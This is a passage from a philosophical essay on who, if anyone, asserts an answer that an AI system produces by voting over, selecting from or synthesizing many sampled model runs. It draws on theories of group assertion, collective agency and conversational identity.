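The synthesizer can assert an answer even if it just copies the majority, although this case seems to weaken the view. Suppose it writes "The bridge opened in 1932" only because six of the ten samples give that year. People often assert things on no better basis. Someone who repeats a rumour as fact has still asserted it, and we can criticise her carelessness without concluding that somebody else was speaking.

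But she could have doubted the rumour. If a synthesizer always returned the majority answer, a developer could replace it with a few lines of counting code and the user would get the same dates. The synthesizer would choose the wording but not the claim. So the last-trajectory view is plausible for a synthesizer that accepts the majority answer when it could have rejected it, and much less plausible for one that can only copy. HeavySkill's synthesizer seems able to reject the majority answer, since copying could explain the 500 problems it fixed only if the right answer was already the most common one in all of them. KARL's can too, but it has to rely on its own knowledge and searches because it sees no reasoning.

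Now suppose that all ten samples give 1932 and the synthesizer writes 1934. The synthesizer's trajectory is the only one the assertion could belong to, because no other contains the claim. The assertion also doesn't fit the model's output distribution for the user's question, which apparently favours 1932 very strongly. The model wrote 1934 in response to a different and much longer prompt.

This case fits the last-trajectory view best, but it may also be where the user should be most careful. The last call is one run against ten from the same model, and it may have corrected a mistake that all ten made or made one itself. Readers would expect a historian who rejected ten accounts to mention them, but a synthesizer following the rule to give only the final answer leaves them out.

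A synthesizer can also join two half-answers. If one sample gives 1932 as the year workers finished a bridge and another gives 1934 as the year a minister opened it, the synthesizer may put both facts in one sentence. Neither sample connects them, so the claim that they concern the same bridge belongs to the last call. If one run had confused the bridge with another of the same name, the combined sentence could be false even though each half was true of some bridge. The merged list of customers adds a similar claim. As an answer to "Which customers complained?", it suggests that the list is complete, though neither run had found every customer on it.

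Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, constructed a case in which two models answer a yes-or-no question and neither answer alone is any guide to the truth. The summarizer has a hint of its own, which is right whenever the two models agree and wrong whenever they disagree. If it knows this, it can always work out the truth, whereas with any other pair of models in the example it is right at most 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues admit that the case is artificial, but it shows that an answer can depend on samples that don't support it. Such samples are less like sources than like instrument readings that the summarizer has to interpret, which makes the conclusion even more clearly the summarizer's own.

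### Other people's testimony or its own notes

KARL uses the same model to produce the samples and to write the final answer, and HeavySkill does so by default. The last call might therefore be like a person repeating what others told her or like a person reviewing her own notes. Someone who repeats what a friend told her can respond to "Is that true?" by referring the questioner to the friend, which Marsili counts as a legitimate response, but someone who reads a conclusion from her own notes has nobody to refer the questioner to, because she reached it herself.

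The samples look like notes because the call that writes the answer uses the same weights, the numbers fixed in the network by training. Samples from one model also tend to be wrong on the same questions, so consulting them is more like rereading a notebook than asking several people. But two speakers can make the same errors without being one speaker. If identical twins with the same teachers made all the same mistakes, one twin's word would still be testimony to the other.

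The last call also has no memory of writing the samples, which arrive as text in its prompt just as another model's samples would. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct synthesize samples from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves only 12.8% of the AIME 2025 problems on its own, fewer than the smaller model does, yet its syntheses were more accurate than the average sample. So a synthesizer can usefully combine samples it didn't write, and the procedure doesn't require it to treat them as its own.

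On balance, the last call reads the samples as testimony, but it can't ask for the reasons behind them, as a person could ask a friend. The run that produced each sample is over, and under KARL's design the last call never received even the run's reasoning. If the last call owes the user grounds for its answer, it can't provide them by pointing to a sample.

Parallel-Synthesis comes closer to memory, because the caches carry traces of each run's instructions and search results, including some that the synthesizer never reads as text. Even so, the model couldn't readily use the caches as its own memory. It solved 10.0% of the AIME 2024 problems from caches before Liu and colleagues trained it to use them, and 63.3% afterwards.

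The answer is clearer in the branching design, because the run that opens the paths also reads them and writes the answer, with everything it wrote before the branch still in its context. The paths are its own lines of thought, and a sentence in one need not be an assertion, any more than "Suppose it opened in 1932" is when someone is thinking aloud. Zheng and colleagues remark that people who think in parallel usually voice only the summary. They also found that as training went on, the model branched later and came to use the paths to check an answer it had already reached, in which case the paths aren't sources of the answer.

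One could object that the difference is only in how the text is arranged. A developer could paste KARL's separate answers between Path tags and let the model continue from there, and paths behind a mask have no more contact with each other than separate samples do. HeavySkill's version for coding assistants falls in between, because a coordinating model starts the separate runs, collects their results and compares them itself. Whether a system contains one trajectory or several therefore depends partly on how developers arrange the text. This blurs the line between notes and testimony, but it doesn't affect who states the answer, because in each arrangement the answer is stated in the last stretch of text.

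### A mean has no writer

On the last-trajectory view, an answer averaged by code has no speaker. Suppose five runs put the chance that the bridge will close for repairs next year at 40%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 90%. The mean is 70%, which none of them gave. If a synthesizer read the five forecasts and wrote "70%", it would be the last trajectory and therefore the speaker. A line of code that averages the forecasts isn't a trajectory, so the same figure from the same runs would then have no speaker.

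A defender of the view can accept this, since a device that averages five thermometers doesn't assert the temperature either. The case is harder if the code passes its result to a model call that puts it into words. That call writes "There is a 70% chance that the bridge will close", so it is the last trajectory, but like the synthesizer that can only copy, it doesn't determine the content of what it writes.

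An operator can have good reasons not to let the model set the final number, as the forecasting results of Alur and colleagues showed. Their finished system corrects the supervisor agent's probability afterwards, so the user reads a different number from the one in the last trajectory.

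## The whole system as speaker, compared with groups that assert

An averaged forecast of 70% has a speaker if the composite system counts as one, because the system as a whole issued the forecast. A committee can likewise announce a compromise that none of its members proposed. One way to test the idea is to ask what makes such an announcement the committee's own, and whether a system that combines samples meets the same conditions.

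Ludwig (2020), in *What are Group Speech Acts?*, distinguishes two ways to think about a group that speaks. If the group is an agent with its own beliefs and intentions, its speech is just individual speech and needs no special theory. If it is only its members acting together, we need to explain how several people's acts add up to one assertion. Ludwig takes the second view of human groups, but either could apply to an AI system that combines samples. The samples might be members who speak together, or the system might be a single agent that contains several runs.

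### How groups assert

Lackey's *Group Assertion* (2017) describes two ways for a group to assert something. One is coordinated group assertion, in which the members coordinate their individual acts so that they all reasonably intend to convey the claim together through those acts. Her example is stranded tourists who work together to spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. A research team that composes a sentence together also asserts it in this way. But if each member writes a separate part of an article, Lackey counts the result as a collection of individual assertions.

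The more common way is through a spokesperson, who may be an outsider such as a lawyer. In this authority-based kind, a group asserts a claim $p$, which belongs to some domain of topics $d$, if and only if a spokesperson meets three conditions:

1. She reasonably intends to convey $p$ through the content of what she communicates.
2. She has the authority to convey information in $d$.
3. She does so in virtue of her authority as the group's representative.

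In Lackey's main example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells a hired spokesperson that its official view, no matter what, is that smoking is safe. A reporter asks whether smoking causes a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson says it doesn't. Lackey holds that the company has asserted this and that the spokesperson, contrary to Butlin and Viebahn's view, has asserted nothing. The usual rules for assertion concern what the asserter knows or has reason to believe, but a spokesperson does her job properly if she states the company's view, whatever she thinks of it.

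The third condition separates bad spokespersons from some rogue ones. If a bad spokesperson who hasn't listened properly at board meetings says that smoking causes emphysema, she commits the company to that claim, and the company must retract it. A rogue spokesperson who says the same thing to expose the company speaks only for herself.

Ludwig calls the spokesperson a proxy agent and says her position is a status that people give her, much as banknotes are money because people treat them as money. Lackey argues against an earlier version of this theory, in which both the group and its audience have to accept the spokesperson. She imagines a police chief who has the sole power to appoint a spokesperson and chooses a woman named Jane. The town is so sexist that the officers and the public refuse to recognise her. Jane still speaks for the department because the chief appointed her under its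 rules. According to Lackey, such authority can come from a vote, a contract, tradition, a lack of objections or even force.

Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, rejects the division into two kinds. He argues that it leaves out some assertions by research groups, which he calls radically collaborative, and wrongly includes groups acting as proxies for an individual. A team of lawyers drafting a statement for one client might illustrate the second problem. They coordinate their acts and intend to convey the claim together, but the claim is the client's. He instead proposes a single test, under which speakers make a group assertion only if they exercise an authority to assert on the group's behalf. His doctoral thesis, *Groups can speak* (2025), extends the test to all group speech acts.

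### Samples as members of a group

Samples generated in parallel don't meet the conditions for coordinated assertion, because a run ordinarily has no information that other runs exist. Ludwig notes that people who each sing "Happy Birthday" to someone at the same time, but not together, don't jointly wish her anything, even if they sound exactly like a group singing. Similarly, six runs that all write 1932 don't jointly assert it.

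A vote among people can be a collective speech act. In a roll-call vote, as Ludwig describes it, the members jointly decide on a position and declare it, and those who lose are committed to the result because they accepted the procedure. The members are also the first audience for the result. A run hasn't accepted any procedure and doesn't receive the result. Ludwig doesn't count drawing straws or flipping a coin as a group speech act, because from the group's point of view the outcome depends on chance and isn't something the group does. A selector that picks a sample at random, with better odds for higher scores, is partly such a draw.

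A developer could tell each run that nine others are answering the same question and that the user will receive the majority answer. DuVall would probably not expect this to help. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), he argues that language models can't recognise their dependence on others and so can't belong to a group that collectively understands something. A similar argument would apply to groups that assert. But if a run reads about the other nine and writes its date as a bare year so that the votes will match, it is at least responding to its dependence on them, and it isn't clear what more recognition would take. The prompt still wouldn't let the runs coordinate. Lackey's tourists can see which letter is missing and fetch more stones, whereas a run can't see what the others have written and can't withdraw if it disagrees with the result.

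That leaves the possibility that the aggregator is the samples' spokesperson. The table applies the three conditions for authority-based assertion.

| Condition | Voting | Selection | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to convey the answer | No, because counting code intends nothing | Not if it only scores, but perhaps if it reads the samples | Perhaps, if chatbots can intend anything |
| Has authority to speak for the samples | The samples gave it none | The samples gave it none | The samples gave it none |
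| Acts as their representative | Comes closest, because it returns what most of them gave | No, because it may overrule most of them | Only if its task is to report their view |

Voting reflects the samples best, but no part of the voting process could intend to convey the answer. The final model call in synthesis is the most likely to have that intention, but its purpose usually isn't to represent the samples.

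Lackey discusses a case very close to voting or averaging. Three members of a committee each upload information to an automated system, which combines it and reports, as the committee's view, something none of them is aware of. She says this is an assertion only in an extended sense, because nobody intends to convey the result. She adds that the members could learn something new from the report, which she takes as a sign that they would be learning from the system and not from the committee.

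The second point seems weaker than the first. Lackey allows that a spokesperson may know more than the group she represents. If a company's lawyer correctly answers a legal question that the directors had never considered, the company has asserted her answer, and the directors could learn it from the news. So a group can learn from its own assertions. The first point, the absence of any intention, doesn't apply to a system whose final step is a model call that can intend to convey something, if there are such calls.

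### Can the design appoint a spokesperson?

The police case suggests that the samples' ignorance may not matter. Jane doesn't need the officers' acceptance because the department's rules let the chief appoint her. Perhaps an operator can likewise appoint the final call to speak for the samples by building the system so that only the final call's output reaches the user.

But Jane's department exists before she is appointed, and it has policies and a position for her to represent. Suppose instead that a publisher collects letters about the bridge from ten strangers and hires a writer to produce one article from them. Nobody has authorised the writer to speak for the strangers, so she speaks for herself or for the publisher. Similarly, an operator can give the final call the sole right to answer the user, but that doesn't give it the right to answer on behalf of the samples.

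The instructions that developers write also count against treating the synthesizer as a spokesperson for the samples. Lackey holds that a spokesperson should say whatever best reflects the group's view, but HeavySkill's instructions let the synthesizer reject every sample. A synthesizer that did so would be a bad spokesperson for them, though it may have done exactly what its developers wanted. A synthesizer told to report what most of the runs concluded would be more like a spokesperson. Its natural output would then be "Most runs gave 1932", which is a claim about the runs and not about the bridge.

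Applying Garibay Garcia's test also requires asking whom the final call has authority to speak for. The most plausible answer is the operator, which would make the combined answer an ordinary proxy assertion. The group making the assertion would then be a company, and the samples would be part of its equipment rather than members of it.

### The system as an agent in its own right

Ludwig's other option, an agent in its own right, doesn't require the samples to be members of anything. The best-known account of groups as agents is *Group Agency* (2011) by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They hold that an agent has states that represent how things are and states that specify how it wants them to be. It must also be able to process both, so that it acts when the world doesn't match what it wants. This standard is low enough that their first example of an agent is a small robot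 that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright.

A fixed pipeline of a model and a selector arguably meets part of this standard, since its scores represent something about the samples and it acts by issuing one of them. But it runs once and stops, so unlike the robot, which can look again to see whether the cylinder is still lying down, it never checks whether its answer was true or conflicts with yesterday's. List and Pettit expect a group agent to keep its judgements consistent, which majority voting on connected questions can't guarantee. For a group to be held responsible, they also require that it face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. A vote-counting program can't judge options, and although a synthesizer might, that ability would belong to the final call as much as to the whole system.

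Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a criterion that says nothing about inner states. A group is a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what it does, including after somebody interferes with its parts. They start with what it takes for one part to be an agent. Let $\tilde{s}$ be the part's policy, the rule by which it turns inputs into actions, and let $\tilde{c}$ stand for the mechanisms of everything else. The part is an agent with the goal $\mathcal{U}$ if, whatever $\tilde{c}$ is, its policy is a best response:

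$$\tilde{s} \in \arg\max_{\tilde{s}'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}',\,\tilde{c}}\,[\,\mathcal{U}\,]$$

By this definition, a stone is an agent whose goal every outcome satisfies equally. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude such cases by calling an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in response to at least some changes in $\tilde{c}$.

They then compare a detailed model of all the parts with a simple model in which the group is one agent. For any permitted change $\tilde{y}$ to the parts, the two have to agree:

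$$\mathbb{P}^{\text{detailed}}_{\tilde{y}}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}^{\text{simple}}_{\omega(\tilde{y})}\big(V^*\big)$$

Here $\omega$ translates the change into the terms of the simple model, and $\tau$ translates the detailed outcomes $V$ into those terms. Changing the parts and then simplifying should give the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding change.

Their main example is actor-critic, a common machine learning design. The actor chooses actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, while the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can be modelled as one agent that does.

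They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well treating each country as a single agent predicted the results. Compared with a baseline that assumed no change, the prediction error was 88.6% lower when each country took the median of its citizens' preferred levels, but 9.3% higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided. So whether voters amount to one agent depends partly on the voting rule. Unlike samples, the simulated citizens adjusted their votes to what everyone else was doing.

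That difference matters because Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts' policies respond to changes elsewhere in the group. In an ordinary deployed system, the model's weights and the selector's code are fixed. If the operator installs a verifier that prefers short answers, the user will receive shorter answers, but the model will generate long and short samples as often as before. By this criterion, a fixed pipeline isn't a non-trivial agent. If the developers retrained the model against the new verifier, its samples would change in response, as the actor's choices do with a new critic. A system that includes its own training might therefore qualify.

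But a single model with fixed weights fails the same test. It responds differently to different prompts, but its policy, the rule that links prompts to responses, does not change with its surroundings. The test therefore gives no reason to treat the final call, rather than the whole system, as the speaker. Passing the test would not be enough to make something a speaker either, since a fox is an agent but asserts nothing.

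The composite seems to do well on two of the five tests, the origin of the content and control over whether it is issued, partly because it contains every component that could have produced the claim or stopped it. The building that houses the computers also contains those components, so it would do just as well. Agency would have given us a reason to draw the boundary around exactly the model, the sampling procedure and the aggregator, and without some such reason we can't show that the composite is the speaker.

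### Papers that nobody can vouch for

Some scientific papers have so many authors that no one person understands the whole. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, from two teams at the CERN laboratory, lists 5,154 authors. The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg have written about such research, in which specialists at different sites make judgement calls that the others often cannot check. They connect authorship with accountability and argue that in these projects it can be unclear who, if anyone, can answer for the result.

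Combined answers have the same problem on a smaller scale. A verifier can't explain the reasoning in the sample it picked, a synthesizer may have received the answers it merged without their reasoning, and the operator hasn't read any of the reasoning. Still, most people would say the CERN teams asserted a value for the mass. If so, a system isn't disqualified as a speaker just because no part of it can vouch for the whole answer.

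Members of a large scientific collaboration can refuse to take part in a claim, trace an error in it and correct it in the group's name. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. Some members declined to sign the paper. Others kept looking for a fault in the equipment, and the next year the collaboration announced that it had found a badly connected cable. Samples in a pipeline can do none of this, because each run is over before the answer goes out. Samples from one model also don't contribute different expertise, as physicists and statisticians do, so ten of them are more like one author listed ten times than ten coauthors.

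Garibay Garcia's account suggests why a paper like the one on the Higgs boson can still be a group's assertion. The people who submit it have the authority to publish in the collaboration's name, and the other members needn't be able to defend every step. The comparison therefore gives less support to the view that the composite asserts the answer, because the final call has no such authority to speak for the samples.

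### Competing drafts in one speaker

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that when a person speaks, many half-formed phrases compete, and what the person means is settled along with the words that win. In his view, nobody inside the person's head first decides what to say and then puts it into words. If Dennett is right, a woman who says "It opened in 1932" may have come close to saying 1934, but we would still say that one person made one claim. By analogy, competition among samples is no reason to think that a combined answer has several speakers, or none.

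Dennett's theory is controversial, but the argument works even if the theory is false, because if we found out that people do speak in this way, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever asserted anything.

The analogy has a different weakness. The woman hears herself speak and can say "1932, no, sorry, 1934". She will also remember the claim tomorrow and may act on it. This continuity makes it natural to treat the competing phrases as hers. A parliament also produces one text from competing drafts, but each of those drafts had its own speaker. So competition is compatible with one speaker or with many, and Dennett's case removes an objection to the composite without giving a positive reason to accept it.

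### Replacing the whole system with one run

A second argument for the composite starts from the fact that any aggregator defines a probability for every answer the system could issue. If the samples are independent given the prompt, that probability is

$$Q(\hat{y} \mid x) = \sum_{y^1, \dots, y^N} P(y^1 \mid x) \cdots P(y^N \mid x) \; \Pr\big[F(y^1, \dots, y^N) = \hat{y}\big]$$

The sum runs over every possible set of $N$ samples. Each term is the probability of drawing that set times the probability that the aggregator then returns $\hat{y}$. In the earlier five-sample vote between A and B, the sum was 0.683 for A.

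A developer could in principle train a second model to give A with probability 0.683 in a single run, and to match the voting system on every other question. Its users would receive the same answers equally often. The argument goes that if a single run's answer has one speaker, so does the voting system's, because users couldn't notice any difference. The number of samples therefore can't determine who speaks.

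The obvious reply is that what happens inside a system can matter even if nobody outside could notice. In the standard example, from 1981, Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. When a user types something, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. The machine would converse very well, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

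If he is right, two systems can produce identical words while only one has a mind of its own, and it seems equally possible for them to have different speakers. An actor on stage and a man in the street may shout "Fire!" in the same way, though only the man in the street is asserting that there is a fire. So identical answers don't show that two systems have the same speaker.

But Block's machine doesn't show that the number of samples is an internal difference that matters. His machine counts as unintelligent because people composed all of its replies in advance. The trained imitation is far too small to store an answer to every possible question, so it has to work out most of its answers, as the original model did. And a system could draw fifty samples from a table like Block's and take a vote without becoming any more intelligent. So the number of samples can vary without changing the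 kind of structure that Block's example is about.

The voting system and its imitation still differ. The voting system can report that three of its five samples gave A, whereas the imitation has no count to report. If the developers correct a wrong date in the original model, the voting system's answers will change too, but the imitation will keep giving the old date until someone corrects it separately. These differences matter on the commitment account because they affect which grounds the system can give and how a correction reaches the next user.

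The argument is also hard to use in support of the composite, because it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the same speaker is there before and after the replacement. But the replacement removes the sampling procedure and the vote, which were parts of the composite, so a speaker that survives it can't be the composite. It would have to be something that stays, such as the operator or the assistant that the user thinks she is talking to. (A weather service that replaces a panel of forecasters with one person trained to match the panel's verdicts is still the same service.) On the second reading, the argument means only that each system is a single speaker, though not the same one. This is consistent with the composite view, but it already assumes that the single run's answer belongs to the system as a whole.

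A defender of the composite might say that the whole understands the answer even if no part does. John Searle considered a similar claim in 1980, when he imagined himself in a room, following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and receive sensible answers, yet Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands it. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

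Many philosophers aren't convinced by Searle's answer, because the man might be running a process that understands Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a computer can run a program without having all of its properties. The answer is more persuasive when applied to voting. Suppose a clerk receives ten slips in a language he can't read, matches them by shape and hands over the most common one. If anyone understands the slips, the people who wrote them do, and the matching doesn't seem to add any understanding, whether he does it on paper or in his head. In synthesis, any understanding would most naturally belong to the final call, because it reads the samples. But Searle denies that running a program is ever enough for understanding, so his argument can't be used to defend the final call against the composite.

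Someone who accepts the commitment account could say that a speaker doesn't have to understand what it asserts. A company can be bound by a contract that its director signed in a language she can't read. But the company can pay damages, has a reputation to lose, and will still exist next year. Someone who thinks the composite is the speaker would have to explain how anyone could hold a model, a sampling procedure and an aggregator to an answer without in practice turning to the company that runs them.

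## The conversation or character as speaker, and who answers follow-up questions

A user who doubts an answer usually asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation before contacting the company, and the assistant that replies seems to be the one that answered before. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, imagines a chatbot that says it is happy to have helped and, when the user objects, replies "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively". The "I" in that reply has to refer to the same speaker in both turns. That speaker can't extend much beyond the conversation, because the chatbot could reasonably deny a remark made only in another one. So perhaps the speaker is whatever lasts through one conversation, however many samples went into each turn.

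### A thread of instances

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity that depends on a conversation's memory, not to the weights or the hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes his reasons for rejecting the alternatives. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that stays the same while a conversation develops, and because it behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. He rejects the hardware because one chip may serve many conversations at once, and one conversation may move from a server in New York to another in Texas. He also rejects the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs on a single conversation on whatever hardware, because some services switch models partway through and the user still seems to be talking to the same assistant.

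Chalmers therefore chooses the thread. In the definition quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a thread is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. An instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history (its context plus the latest input and output) as its own context. The essay *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* repeats his comparison of the thread to an online shopping cart, which is real and keeps its contents even though it runs on many machines. Chalmers claims little about the thread's mind. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", which anything has if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, and he accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them too.

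Nothing in this definition limits an instance to one successor. If the bridge question comes up in the middle of a conversation and the system draws ten samples, it sends the same history to ten runs. Read literally, the definition then implies that the thread splits ten ways. What happens afterwards depends on the aggregator:

| Aggregator | What enters the record | What happens to the ten threads |
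|---|---|---|
| Selection | The output of one run | One continues and nine end |
| Voting, if the system prints only the year | The answer that six runs gave | Six join into one and four end |
| Averaging | A number that no run gave | All ten end |
| Synthesis | The output of the final call | All ten end, and the final call's thread continues only on a looser reading |

The looser reading is necessary because the final call's context included the samples, which the next instance usually doesn't receive. The literal wording also fails for a system that draws only one sample but deletes the model's reasoning between turns, so insisting on it would be unfair. But if the next instance only has to receive the issued answer, the definition no longer determines which runs belong to the speaker.

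Two of Chalmers's standards for a conversational partner also conflict here. The partner should actually produce the outputs it seems to produce, and its apparent beliefs should be coherent. A speaker made up of all ten runs produced the answer, but it also gave three different dates for the bridge. Excluding the runs that differ from the answer makes the speaker coherent. But when the answer is an average, every run differs from it, so excluding them leaves nothing that produced the answer.

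Congdon thinks even a thread is too coarse. A developer could in principle alternate between two models token by token, and he expects the text would still make sense. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. That may be a fair point about minds, but something that lasts for one token can't make or retract the claim that a bridge opened in 1932.

### One file, many doctors

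Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness*, thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Each step in a conversation is a separate processing event, and successive steps may take place in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Only the text connects them. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at each appointment. The doctors are still different people even if each one passes a full transcript to the next.

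Birch's comparison extends to combined answers. Ten doctors read the patient's file separately, six suggest the same diagnosis, and a clerk writes it in the file and throws the other notes away. When the patient comes back and asks "Are you sure?", an eleventh doctor has to answer from a file that doesn't show the disagreement. If Birch is right, no speaker lasts from one turn to the next, so it makes no sense to ask whether the speaker split during a turn. Combining samples only means that separate events happen in parallel as well as one after another.

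Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text connects the steps, because a model's caches link each new token to the earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than today's largest, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links. Some of them carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude had begun the line. If the conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds almost the same internal states by rereading the transcript, so the next doctor would be more like the previous one with her thoughts restored.

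This reply works better for a single run than for a combined answer, because the model can rebuild only what the transcript supports. If the system keeps the full text of a selected sample, rereading it should roughly restore the states behind that sample. If it keeps only "1932", rereading can't restore the reasoning of any of the six runs that gave that year. When the answer is an average, there were never such states behind it to restore. Beckmann and Butlin also hold that a change of model brings a new mind, so they would count two minds if one model writes the answer and another handles the follow-up.

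Birch also points out that, because sampling is random, a model's state at one step leaves many states possible at the next. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* responds with the example of a man who lists five things he might do this afternoon, gives each a probability, and commits himself to whatever a random device picks. If it picks a walk, the man who walks is clearly the man who wrote the list. That seems right for the choice of a single token, where the other options were only ever probabilities. The discarded samples are different because each run had already produced a date, as if the man had done all five things and then kept only the walk.

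### A character that several runs can play

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, agree with Birch that no single model instance need last through a conversation, but they think he is wrong about where the speaker is. They think it is a character that exists in the exchange between user and model. They build on Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every physical detail. On this approach, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the best way to predict what it does. Nobody could predict a chatbot's next reply from the activity of the chips, but people can often predict it from what the assistant seems to know and want.

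Some characters fail this test. When two friends play a queen and a bard in Dungeons & Dragons, one can predict the game just as well from what the friends want and believe, so there are two minds at the table, not four. Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, fails because it does nothing unless something pushes it. Two castaways guessing at its moods would have no reason to agree. A chatbot replies, so two users can test the same guess against what it says.

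Keeling and Street think a character lasts because its later states build on its earlier ones. For example, if a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it may apologise more profusely the next time. Different model instances can produce the character's turns, as twin brothers live as one magician in the film *The Prestige*. (By the reasoning about the queen and the bard, the twins would be enough to explain the magician, with no need for him to have a separate mind. Keeling and Street suppose he has one only as an illustration.) They leave open whether Dennett's approach is correct, and they don't claim that characters are conscious.

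On this view, the discarded samples were probably never part of the conversation. Keeling and Street hold that a character a model could play but hasn't played in any actual exchange is only a potential mind. The sample that gave 1929 likewise seems to be only a potential turn, since the user never saw it and couldn't respond to it. If she asks, "Didn't you also say 1929?", the assistant can truthfully say no.

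The conversation can be described as branching, but "rejoining" is a poor word for how the samples become one answer. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) defines a conversation's state $S$ as an ordered list of messages, and a branch as that list with further messages added at the end. Ten samples would then create ten branches, $S \oplus y^1$ to $S \oplus y^{10}$, where $\oplus$ means adding to the end. The record that survives is $S \oplus \hat{y}$, which is one of the ten branches under selection but an eleventh list, matching none of them, under averaging.

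It also matters whether anyone can continue the conversation from a branch. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes two commands in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that differ in this respect. One copies the conversation and moves the user into the copy to continue there. The other starts a helper that inherits the full conversation and returns a result, while its tool calls stay out of the user's context. The copy is a second conversation, but the helper's work is more like private preparation for the next remark. Samples that the system draws and deletes within a turn resemble the helper's work. They would be real branches if the interface displayed all ten and let the user reply to each.

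Shanahan observes that a conversation consists of a text and a program, so it is easy to copy it, alter the copies and keep only some of them, though doing this to a self would be an affront to a human being. This is some reason not to rely on human intuitions about splitting. Once we know which texts the system kept and who could respond to them, there may be no further fact about whether the conversation "really" split.

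### "Are you sure?"

Suppose ten samples split six, three and one, and the system issues the majority answer, "The bridge opened in 1932", and keeps only that sentence. The user then asks, "Are you sure?" The run that replies receives her original question, the issued answer and her challenge, but no record of the vote or of the four samples that disagreed.

The run answering the follow-up question might reply, "Yes, newspapers covered the opening ceremony in 1932." The user will probably take this as the reason for the original answer, though perhaps none of the six runs behind that answer mentioned a newspaper. The new run may also be repeating the date largely because it is already in the conversation. An article on chatbots by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes how language models use past output as a guide to what should come next, which people with a stable view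 of their own don't need to do.

Or the run might reply, "Sorry, it was 1934." It would withdraw, without new evidence, an answer that most samples supported. If the follow-up run ignored the record and answered the original question afresh, with probabilities of 0.6 for 1932, 0.3 for 1934 and 0.1 for 1929, it would contradict the issued answer 40% of the time. In practice the record and the user's doubt both affect the reply, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

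A system could instead vote again. With ten new samples, the same assumptions and ties broken at random, it would contradict itself about 16% of the time. That is steadier, but a second vote for 1932 does little to confirm the first, because samples from one model share their sources of error. The reply is now a combined answer too. If the speaker of "1932" is whoever later defends it, we would still have to work out who is speaking in the defence, and another "Are you sure?" would raise the problem again. Treating the conversation as the speaker avoids this regress, since all the turns belong to it.

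If the system keeps the samples and gives them to the follow-up run, the reply can be more candid: "Six of ten attempts gave 1932, but three gave 1934, so I'm not certain." The record must also include the rule that decided the outcome, since ten samples alone don't show that the system took a vote or what scores a verifier gave. The samples would also have an odd status for Keeling and Street, who locate the character in a workspace that user and model share, because a follow-up run could draw on samples the user has never seen.

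The system that keeps only the answer fails more or less badly depending on what the user wanted to know. If the user meant "Is that true?", a reason found afterwards can be a good one. A historian who gives a date from memory and looks up a source when challenged has defended her claim, and a follow-up run that searches an archive and finds a report of the opening has defended the answer in the same way. On the commitment account of assertion, a speaker owes this kind of response. But if the user meant "Why did you tell me 1932?", the historian can say that she was going from memory, while the follow-up run has no record of the vote, so any account it gives of how the answer came about is a guess.

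Retraction is easier, because one can take back a statement without knowing why anybody made it. But *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that, in the short term, a conversation influences only its own continuation. If the assistant withdraws 1932 in one conversation, a user who received the same answer earlier won't hear of it, and another may still receive it later. The operator could correct the answer for all of them.

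### Making a claim and inheriting one

One could object that the conversation is a good candidate for the party that has to deal with the claim later, but that this doesn't show it made the claim. Similarly, a woman who inherits a house may have to pay off a loan she never took out. Ten runs and some counting code produced the date. If the user reads "1932" and closes the window, any assertion has already taken place, even though nobody will ever defend or retract it.

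Forged lines strengthen the objection. Rethink Priorities notes that developers can supply lines labelled as the assistant's, and that a model processes them in the same way as text it generated. Suppose an operator inserts "The bridge opened in 1907" into the assistant's side of the record. In the next run, the model may defend 1907 as readily as it would have defended 1932. If taking over the defence of a claim were enough to make it one's own, the character would have asserted that the bridge opened in 1907.

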